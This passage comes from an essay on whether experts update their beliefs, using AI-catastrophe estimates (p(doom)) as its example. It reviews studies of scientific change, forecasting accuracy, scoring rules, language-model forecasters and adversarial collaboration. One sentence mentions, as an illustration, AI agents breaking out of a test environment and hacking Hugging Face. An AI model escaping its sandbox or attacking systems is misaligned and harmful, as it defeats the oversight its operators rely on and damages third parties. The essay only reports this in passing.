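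Counting who "accepted" a theory also hides which parts of it each scientist accepted and how confident they were. Larson's *The Reception of Darwinism in the Nineteenth Century* reports that virtually every biologist accepted evolution by 1880, yet natural selection, Darwin's explanation for it, was losing support. A biologist could therefore accept evolution while rejecting natural selection. And a naturalist whose confidence in evolution rose from 5% to 40% would still have counted as an opponent, despite a large update.

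### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's claim using actual deaths. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

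After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. These non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%, but no more of the least-cited papers.

This supports Planck less than it appears to, because Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, not beliefs. The new authors were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they weren't old rivals whose arguments the dead scientist had refused to hear. Their papers generally didn't overturn the subfield's accepted views, but applied newer ideas from elsewhere to its existing questions.

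The outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to compete with a famous scientist. Few of the 452 scientists could have kept them out directly. In their last five years, only three sat on panels reviewing grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. But papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with an above-median number of citations, compared with 4% after the death of a less-cited one. The rise tended to be smaller where the scientist's surviving collaborators had influence over journals and funding, although those differences weren't always statistically significant.

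In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their leading position in a field "a bit too long". A scientist could do that while updating their own beliefs perfectly. If a famous AI researcher's p(doom) discourages junior colleagues from publishing a different one, the range of published estimates will change slowly even if nobody is slow to update. Whether AI research works this way is unknown, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

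### Continental drift

The dispute over whether continents move is a better case for studying changes of belief, because several participants published on one side before joining the other. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most American geologists rejected it for the next half century. Harold Jeffreys, an influential British geophysicist, argued that drift was impossible because no known mechanism could cause it.

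In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge University suggested a way to test a newer version of the idea, in which the seafloor spreads. The Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, and lava records the field's direction as it cools. If new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the rock on each side of a ridge should have magnetic stripes that mirror those on the other. A Canadian geophysicist, Lawrence Morley, had already tried to publish the same idea. Lateral's *Faultlines in geology* reports that he was told it was more suitable for discussion "over martinis" than for a scientific journal. Vine and Matthews published theirs, but convinced few people at first.

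James Heirtzler and Xavier Le Pichon, of the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, were among the unconvinced. In 1965 they published a different explanation for the magnetic pattern over the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. Early the next year Walter Pitman, a doctoral student at the same observatory, plotted readings that the research ship *Eltanin* had taken across a ridge in the South Pacific. The plot looked almost the same forwards and backwards, and it matched the pattern that seafloor spreading should have produced, given what scientists knew about when Earth's magnetic field had reversed. In Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*, Pitman calls the plot a "magic key" because it could also date the continents' movements.

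Heirtzler changed sides within months, and before the end of 1966 he and Pitman had published the profile as evidence for spreading. Le Pichon had just finished a thesis that argued against spreading, and he later recalled going home and telling his wife that its conclusions were wrong. In 1968 he published one of the first models of global plate motion. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics*, Le Pichon (2019) suggests that the resistance was deep-seated because people had always assumed that the ground beneath them was permanent and stable.

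J. Tuzo Wilson had switched earlier and on weaker evidence. In the 1950s he argued that the continents stayed in place while the Earth slowly contracted. By 1963, when he was in his fifties, he was proposing that the Hawaiian islands had formed as the ocean floor slid over a hot spot.

The rest of the profession took longer. In November 1966 many of the leading figures met in New York. According to Eos, this was the first time geologists and geophysicists had met to discuss the new theory. Many of the last holdouts were American and thought the evidence was too thin. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints an April 1967 report that geologists were split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who didn't yet consider it proof. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks Planck was wrong about most scientists, points out that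 plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years.

A few people did fit Planck's description. Jeffreys had still not accepted the theory when he died in 1989. Maurice Ewing, who directed the Lamont observatory, kept opposing it after his own staff had produced some of the best evidence for it. In a similar example that Mercier gives from eighteenth-century chemistry, Joseph Priestley never gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, but most chemists accepted Antoine Lavoisier's alternative within years of its becoming a complete theory.

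The strength of the evidence explains much of how quickly geologists accepted continental drift. Suppose a geologist gave drift a 5% chance in 1965, and the *Eltanin* profile was 200 times as likely if the seafloor spreads as if it doesn't (200 is an invented number, for illustration). By Bayes' rule, the geologist should have moved to 91%. Someone who underreacted as in Augenblick and Rabin's model, with a power of one half, would have treated the 200 as its square root, about 14, and moved to only 43%. A second, independent profile of the same strength would have brought that person to 91% too. Underreaction therefore delays agreement but doesn't prevent it if strong evidence keeps arriving.

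Career incentives also changed with the evidence. Supporting continental drift could reportedly ruin an academic career in American geology before the 1960s, but after about 1970 the risk lay in opposing it. Some later converts may therefore have simply gone along with the majority. This is less likely for Heirtzler and Le Pichon, who switched while the profession was still divided.

Controversies like this one are also a biased sample, because historians write about disputes that ended, and a dispute usually ends because somebody found evidence as good as Pitman's. Scientists would look much less willing to change their minds in a controversy where no such evidence turned up, and the controversy over p(doom) could be one of those.

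### Psychologists and failed replications

Historians have to infer what geologists privately believed in 1965. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, measured 1,096 psychologists' beliefs before and after new evidence arrived. The evidence came from large projects in which many laboratories repeated 27 published studies.

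Before the replication results were out, the psychologists read summaries of some of the original studies. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid then calculated how much each person's estimates would have changed under Bayes' rule, given their starting beliefs and the new data.

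The psychologists updated substantially in the right direction, but by less than the benchmark, both when the replication should have raised their confidence and when it should have lowered it. In a journal article about the same research, McDiarmid and colleagues reported no sign that people with a personal investment in a finding updated less. The psychologists also did not become more critical of a replication when criticising it would have protected their earlier beliefs. People who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more.

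Before seeing any results, some participants had predicted how much various outcomes would change their confidence. On the whole, psychologists updated about as much as they had predicted. They had therefore expected to update by less than the benchmark amount before they knew the results, which is hard to explain as a defensive reaction to an unwelcome result. Part of the shortfall may have been reasonable, because the benchmark assumes that people trust the replication, and a psychologist who knew of other studies supporting the original effect should have moved less.

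McDiarmid's study found that experts underreacted, but it did not find the pattern that entrenchment would predict. It is weaker evidence about public commitment, because with 27 studies and more than a thousand participants, few can have been judging their own discoveries. They also gave their new estimates in a survey, where changing one's mind has few consequences.

### Giving up one's own finding

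Scientists who made the original claim have more to lose by abandoning it. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported in an earlier paper. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own papers (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*). The project accepted only losses of confidence caused by the researcher's own mistakes.

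The project's website got about 4,700 page views, and the public comments were overwhelmingly positive. By July 2018, researchers had submitted statements about six studies. Seven more arrived after the organisers circulated a draft of their article. In Social Science Space (2021), Julia Rohrer recalls that barely anybody submitted a statement, although almost everybody agreed the project was urgently needed.

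Scientists who disowned their own findings were often blunt. Tal Yarkoni described most of the conclusions of his 2005 brain-imaging paper as "absurd on their face". Christopher Chabris withdrew a claim about chess masters he had published in 1992, explaining that he and his co-author had tried many analyses and reported the most favourable. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine acted much faster. Soon after they published a paper on women's make-up preferences, a colleague who wanted to use their data in a workshop questioned the analysis. They spent a couple of days checking, agreed, and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper.

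Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. In only 17% of those cases was the loss of confidence on the public record. The others had several reasons for keeping quiet:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
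| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

The survey recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. Respondents may also prefer to say they were unsure rather than afraid. Still, anyone who judged these scientists by their publications would think most of them had never changed their minds. The most common excuse fits p(doom) even better, because someone who suspects their 10% should now be 7% can always wait until they feel more certain.

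### Whether audiences punish a change of mind

Scientists may be wrong to fear for their reputations. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a well-regarded finding. Some were told to imagine that the finding was their own and say how other scientists would judge them, and the rest that it was someone else's and say how they would judge that person. In half of the scenarios the original scientist admitted online to being wrong, and in the other half stood by the finding. The table gives the average rating of the damage to the scientist's reputation, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

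| | Admits error | Stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Own finding, judgment expected from others | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's finding, own judgment | 2.09 | 2.38 |

In a study by Fetterman and Sassenberg, scientists judged a colleague more kindly for admitting an error, but hardly expected an admission to help themselves. They also expected much harsher treatment than they said they would give. The researchers conclude that scientists overestimate the damage to their reputations. But participants may instead have described themselves as more forgiving than they are. Many also came from Twitter, where supporters of replication were probably overrepresented.

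Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, got a similar result from 4,786 American adults. When a fictional researcher failed to repeat their own finding and published the failure, ratings of the researcher's ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of their ethics by 0.44. When the researcher dismissed the failure instead, the ratings fell by 0.34 and 0.29. Publishing the failure raised perceived ability about as much as a successful replication by someone else did (0.27), and raised perceived ethics more (0.44 compared with 0.28).

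A smaller group of 313 psychology researchers broadly agreed. But they thought a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring, certain results, even though they considered the second a better scientist. Being admired by colleagues for honesty may therefore not help a scientist much in finding a job.

Outside science, people can lose trust by changing course. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), participants read about a chief executive whose company had almost finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated an executive who finished the product anyway as having more integrity and concern for others than one who abandoned it. In a second experiment, 602 people decided how much of a bonus to entrust to a person who had faced the same choice. They handed over 60% of it if the person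 had persisted and 47% if not. Umphres (2020) found that persisting also made people seem more competent and confident, but only if they had already invested in the project.

The persisters partly deserved this trust, since in a third experiment they returned about 15% more money than those who had quit. It also directly tested the effect of an audience. Among the 1,589 participants, those who knew that a partner would see whether they persisted were as likely to persist as those who knew that the partner wouldn't. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them without being watched. This fits Falk and Zimmermann's later conclusion that the wish to be consistent is largely internal.

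These experiments differ in what the person gives up. A scientist who admits an error corrects a claim about the world, while an executive who cancels a project also lets down people who were counting on it. Revising a p(doom) can resemble either case. A researcher who has only written a blog post would just be correcting a claim. But if someone has used a high estimate to persuade people to change careers, donate money or support a law, lowering it could look like abandoning them. Nobody has run either kind of experiment with p(doom), so this is a guess about which results apply to whom.

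Georgetown McDonough School of Business describes experiments, published by Ariella Kristal and Charles Dorison in 2024, in which leaders publicly pledged to change course if a specific thing happened. The pledge helped them keep people's trust when they reversed, presumably because reversing meant keeping a promise. An expert who said in advance what would change their p(doom) might therefore update more, as in Ebersole's anagram experiments, and also keep people's trust.

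### Why some reversals were quick

Jones and DeBruine changed their position within days, and Heirtzler within months. In both cases the evidence was hard to interpret in more than one way. The corrected analysis no longer supported the make-up finding, and the two halves of the *Eltanin* profile matched. The psychologists McDiarmid studied also had good evidence, but each could decide how much to trust a given replication, and they updated less than the evidence warranted.

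The people who reversed quickly also agreed with their critics about how to settle the matter. Jones and DeBruine accepted their colleague's statistical standard, and geologists on both sides could read a magnetic profile. In joint tests of rival theories, scientists try to reach such an agreement before the data arrive. AI researchers have something close to such an agreement about capabilities, since several people with very different views changed their forecasts in response to METR's time horizon. They have no similar measurement for the chance of catastrophe, and people with different views of AI can still interpret the same safety test in opposite ways.

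Scientists differed most in what they lost or gained by changing their minds. Pitman was a student with no theory to defend. Le Pichon had to give up the conclusions of his thesis, but within two years he had a global model that made him far better known than the thesis could have. Geologists who changed their minds in 1966 could immediately use the new theory to explain earthquakes, mountains and the shapes of oceans. An expert who lowers a p(doom) from 20% to 10% gets nothing comparable to work on, and will probably spend the following weeks explaining the old number.

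## Scoring forecasts, and what to do when the question never resolves

People who compete in forecasting tournaments have a reason to revise their forecasts that most experts with a p(doom) don't, because an outdated forecast worsens their score. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) defines as the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.0625 if it doesn't.

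The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating their true credence. If the true credence is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change p(1 − p) but can reduce (p − q)² to zero by saying p. The slow researcher from earlier should have gone to 25% but said 14.5%. Lagging by 0.105 adds 0.105², or about 0.011, to an expected score of 0.1875.

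The researcher might never notice such a small penalty. Three times out of four the event won't happen, and then 14.5% scores better than 25%. The lag worsens the score only when the event happens, from 0.5625 to 0.731. Chance affects the scores so much that it would take about 270 independent questions before the average difference was twice its standard error.

Daily scoring increases the penalty for updating late. In the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a tournament funded by US intelligence between 2011 and 2015, each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and every day it stood counted towards the score. Staying silent therefore had the same effect on the score as repeating the old number. An expert who publicly put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% in 2023 and hasn't mentioned it since faces no such penalty.

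### How experts explain their misses

Before those tournaments, Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from political and economic experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, says participants divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

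Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their views after a failed forecast with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. He divided them into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, hedgehogs made 19% of the required shift and foxes made 59%. If those rates applied to a researcher who should go from 10% to 25%, a hedgehog would stop at about 13% and a fox at about 19%.

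When a forecast missed, the experts held on to the theory behind it by saying that the event would still come, that it had very nearly happened, or that they had been unlucky. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected the idea that history had almost gone another way when this would have undermined a theory they liked, but accepted it when it suited them. The experts who most wanted simple, settled answers did this most.

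These defences would work well for p(doom) estimates. When AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, someone with a high estimate could call it a near miss, and someone with a low one could reply that nothing worse was ever likely. "Off on timing" is even easier to claim when a p(doom) has no deadline. The defences are sometimes valid, because someone who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten and can fairly blame luck for those misses. But Tetlock's experts missed about three times that often, so luck can't have been the main reason.

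Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that better-known experts in Tetlock's data forecast somewhat worse, though the correlation was mild. By Todd's count, the heads of AI companies forecast better than less prominent forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for AI. Fame itself may not make forecasts worse, since experts with one big idea and no doubts probably get invited back on television more often.

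### Frequent small revisions

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how revising forecasts relates to accuracy. It studied 515 Good Judgment volunteers who forecast without seeing one another's answers, on 481 questions that typically stayed open for about three months. On average, they made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points when they revised. In 19% of their entries, they re-entered their previous number.

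The table gives the Brier scores that the study's model predicts for people with different habits. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every penalty, so the slow researcher's score would be 0.022. An average volunteer with no training would score 0.36.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.39 | 0.33 |
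| Size of each revision | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the last number | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The best forecasters revised often and in small steps. After they were named superforecasters and worked in teams, they averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision. Both habits were associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than anyone else but finished with the most accurate forecasts.

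Frequent revisers also knew more and read more, and someone who follows the news closely has more reasons to revise. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that revising more often would make an expert more accurate. Telling a careless forecaster to post a new number every week might only add noise.

The best causal evidence comes from training, which the project randomly assigned to about half of its volunteers. An hour of instruction improved accuracy by 8–10%. The researchers report in Scientific American that trained volunteers also revised their forecasts more often and in smaller steps. But the course covered base rates and ways of combining sources as well as updating, so the change in updating may have been a by-product. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarises a 2021 study by Ville Satopää, Tetlock and others, which found that most known ways of improving forecasts work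 by reducing random error. Trained forecasters may take smaller steps because their estimates vary less at random, without learning any faster.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Making revisions 20–30% larger would have improved scores by only 0.3%, so these volunteers hardly underreacted, at least on average and on questions that would soon have an answer. They also received their scores regularly, and only the fifty most accurate people in each group appeared on a leaderboard. We can't tell from this project how the same people would have behaved with their names on every forecast.

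### When nobody can collect the score

A p(doom) for 2100 will resolve too late for today's experts to learn from the outcome, and the possibility of extinction also distorts the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p, reports q, and is scored with a quadratic penalty, a rule that rewards honesty about elections. If the forecaster receives a score only if humanity survives, the expected penalty is (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q is zero, so the rule rewards forecasters for saying that extinction is impossible, whatever they believe.

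Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, and scoring people on AI questions that resolve sooner does little to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk, so trusting only the most accurate forecasters would barely have narrowed the range of estimates. A good record on other subjects doesn't help much either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September.

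Short-run questions can also show whether experts update as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has given separate probabilities of catastrophe for slow and rapid progress. In 2030, anyone can check whether experts who gave both numbers have moved to the one that matches the progress that occurred, though this won't test whether either number was accurate. Even the best short-run questions may settle little of the disagreement. The Institute brought sceptics and worried experts together, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the top questions was expected to close only about one point of a twenty-point gap between them.

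### Paying people to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. The organisers split good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and each person tries to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

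Forecasters who are scored on how well they predict each other's answers can agree without being right. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all put zero without thinking, all put 100 million after a quick internet search, or all put 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the first two outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always does the serious modelling, that the others know this, and that anyone who did it would get the same number.

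Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. For p(doom), a famous figure such as Hinton's 10% would work just as well, and looking it up is tempting because it takes ten seconds. People who have done the work don't agree on a number either. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were still a factor of eight apart after four months.

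Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment, using questions with checkable answers. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the truth, and both groups were more accurate than people who weren't scored. Applying the method to p(doom) would be harder, though. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, which gave them more reason to be honest than predicting the answers of people of similar skill would. In effect, they had a trusted answer to aim at. To do the same for AI risk, organisers would first have to decide whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts, and that decision would largely determine the result.

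Reciprocal scoring could even reward people for updating slowly. Suppose new evidence warrants going from 10% to 25%, and a forecaster recognizes this but expects the other group to move only to 14.5%. The forecaster would then expect to score best by saying 14.5%. Saying 25% would bring an expected penalty of 0.105², the same amount the slow researcher lost under the Brier score.

Karger and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They grant that forecasters will leave out facts they think the other group has missed, so they recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But AI experts mostly know the same facts and disagree about what they mean, and larger teams don't change that.

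In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who predicted other people's forecasts well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. They may have had better judgment, or they may have held typical views and so found typical people easy to predict. Organisers who gave their forecasts extra weight would get a lower p(doom) without knowing which explanation was right.

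### Bets

Bets have the same problem as scores. Prediction markets can pay out only on events that people can observe, as Alexander notes, and nobody could collect winnings after extinction. Two people can avoid this if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic might hand over $100 today, and the worried person would repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here.

It is hard to infer p(doom) from the terms of such a bet. If money earns 4% a year, $100 grows to $148 in ten years. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance over that time should be willing to repay up to about $164, and one who gives it 20% should go up to $185. But someone who gives it 10% and expects money to earn 5% should go up to $181. An outsider who saw the repayment rise couldn't tell whether the cause was greater fear of AI or a change in interest rates. Both people also have to trust each other to pay, and each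 has bet money on a stated position.

### Forecasts from language models

Language models have no career or following to protect, so they might seem ideal forecasters for this subject. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes weekly catastrophe forecasts from leading models. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and gives probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

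AIRO takes the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family, and reports the median of their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results and compares them with those of the institute's expert panel. The event being forecast is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

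| Catastrophe by | AIRO, September 2026 | Median expert, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models are good forecasters by ordinary standards. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. But those questions resolved within months. AIRO also asks how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected, and Alexander reports that when the Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

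The models' answers aren't independent of the human ones either. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations models gave for their p(doom) mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, even though those models had no access to the web. AIRO's models can look up Hinton's latest interview or the Institute's own panel. If human experts are slow to update, models that rely on their published numbers will be slow too.

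Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave language models news from after their training had ended and compared their revisions with those of human forecasters. The models usually moved in the right direction but much too little, though newer models may do better. Embarrassment can't explain such small revisions in models, which is one more reason not to assume that it explains why people update slowly.

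Models' forecasts also often contradict one another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes this as normal, because developers of forecasting systems usually ask about each event separately and nothing forces the answers to be consistent. A model could, for example, give catastrophe a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast cut one measure of inconsistency by 67% on questions where one event implies another. But the trained model did worse on some negation checks, such as whether the probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 100%.

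When Kauk asked models the same p(doom) question repeatedly, only about half of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings. The rest was chance. Averaging five runs made the results much more stable. A small change in AIRO from one week to the next may therefore be due to chance.

Replacing a model could cause larger changes. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If a newer model with the same forecast as GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to about 7% without any news about AI risk. To tell whether the forecasts respond to evidence, a reader has to follow one model at a time.

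Researchers could then use a test from *Martingale Score* (2025), which applies to language models the rule that the direction of an update should not be predictable. The test checks whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction of its update. If models that start high tend to go higher, and models that start low tend to go lower, they are probably interpreting the evidence to fit their starting probability. With AIRO, researchers would first have to remove the chance variation, because a forecast that is high by luck one week will usually fall the next.

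For quantities that nobody can observe, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) suggests also checking whether a panel of models answers related, verifiable questions correctly, responds to added evidence, and agrees with human experts. In a trial on cybersecurity risk, the models' estimates correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 with known benchmark results. Agreement with experts is the weakest check here, since a model that copied the experts' mistakes would pass it.

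### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes having experts give more than one number instead of finding a better way to score a single probability. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so what he calls your Belief is 1/6. Only two sides definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

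Lohn proposes that experts on AI divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Policymakers can get these numbers by asking the usual question about probability, and also how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C/(C + N).

| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
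|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both of these experts would tell a journalist that their p(doom) is 25%, but they should respond very differently to news. Suppose each learns of a weak piece of evidence for catastrophe, worth 0.1% on Lohn's scale. Under Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining evidence, the ignorant expert's probability rises to 40%, while the other's rises by about 0.02 percentage points. An expert who admits to great ignorance but keeps saying 25% for five years, while researchers publish hundreds of safety results, needs to explain why the estimate hasn't moved. We would expect little movement from someone who claimed to know nearly everything at the start, although critics could fairly question that claim.

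Giving several numbers might also make revising less awkward. An expert at C = 5%, N = 15% and I = 80% might see a good safety result and move ten points from ignorance to N. The implied probability would fall from 25% to about 17%, but the expert could describe this as learning something and wouldn't have to take back the 5%. Nobody has tested whether experts or their audiences would see it that way.

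A wide range can just as easily hide a failure to revise. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) criticizes "might happen" because it can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and a Belief of 5% with a Plausibility of 85% covers almost the same range. Lohn doesn't offer a way to score such answers, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. He also concedes that different ways of combining experts give very different results. For two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the combined Belief is 32% if the remainder is all ignorance. If the remainder is all certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule.

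A range helps only if its ends move, and the ends of Hinton's 10–20% have not. In Kauk's data, models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best estimate but raised the top of their 90% interval, by 2.7 points at the highest setting. A reader who saw only the best estimate would have missed the change. Critics would have four things to check instead of one if an expert published a best estimate, both ends of a range and a deadline, and dated every change.

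## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, but people who disagree about the risk can decide in advance which nearer-term events should change their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree on what each result would mean before they see any data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman began promoting the practice in 2001 as a substitute for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, which he called "angry science".

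### Kahneman's experience

In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traced the idea to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over the role of attention in an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would explain within minutes why it was compatible with her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his theory, he did the same, and he joked that unwelcome results added 15 points to each of their IQs.

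His explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. Before an experiment, it is hard to think of the extra assumption that would let a theory survive a bad result, so people concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to that assumption. They can do this without being dishonest, because they believe their only mistake was to accept the test.

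Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of one of Kahneman's fiercest critics, published a protocol for adversarial collaboration. A mediator trusted by both sides keeps a record of what each predicted. Both sides agree beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose another experiment, using any ideas they had after seeing the unwelcome results.

Even so, Kahneman didn't expect the method to convert anyone. He thought that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and he included himself. He had publicly retracted a book chapter on behavioural priming (the claim, for example, that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly) after other researchers largely discredited the studies. Yet he couldn't name any important opinion that he had changed as a result. He had changed his public position more than his beliefs, whereas people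 usually fear that experts on the record will change their beliefs more than their public positions.

He still recommended the method. It left him on friendlier terms with his opponents and exposed weaknesses that neither side would have tested for alone. Onlookers can also see when an author is saving a theory only by adding excuses, even if the author can't.

### Clark and Tetlock's version

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have developed the method further, with written agreements, neutral arbiters and preregistration (publicly filing predictions and analysis plans before the data arrive). In their version, each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly, then say what data would move it towards that view. One such project studied how people update their beliefs. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), subtitled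 "The Answer Depends on the Question" in an earlier version, tested 6,181 people to see whether conservatives, extremists or neither group respond less to evidence about their political beliefs.

Such mixed results are common. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Five thought their opponents had moved too little. Nobody said the results favoured their opponents, though some participants should have if each side was equally likely to be right.

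However, scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, and nobody from an abandoned project did. One arbiter was also more charitable, saying that no one had completely changed their mind but that no results had yet warranted it.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the relevant network is probably towards the back.

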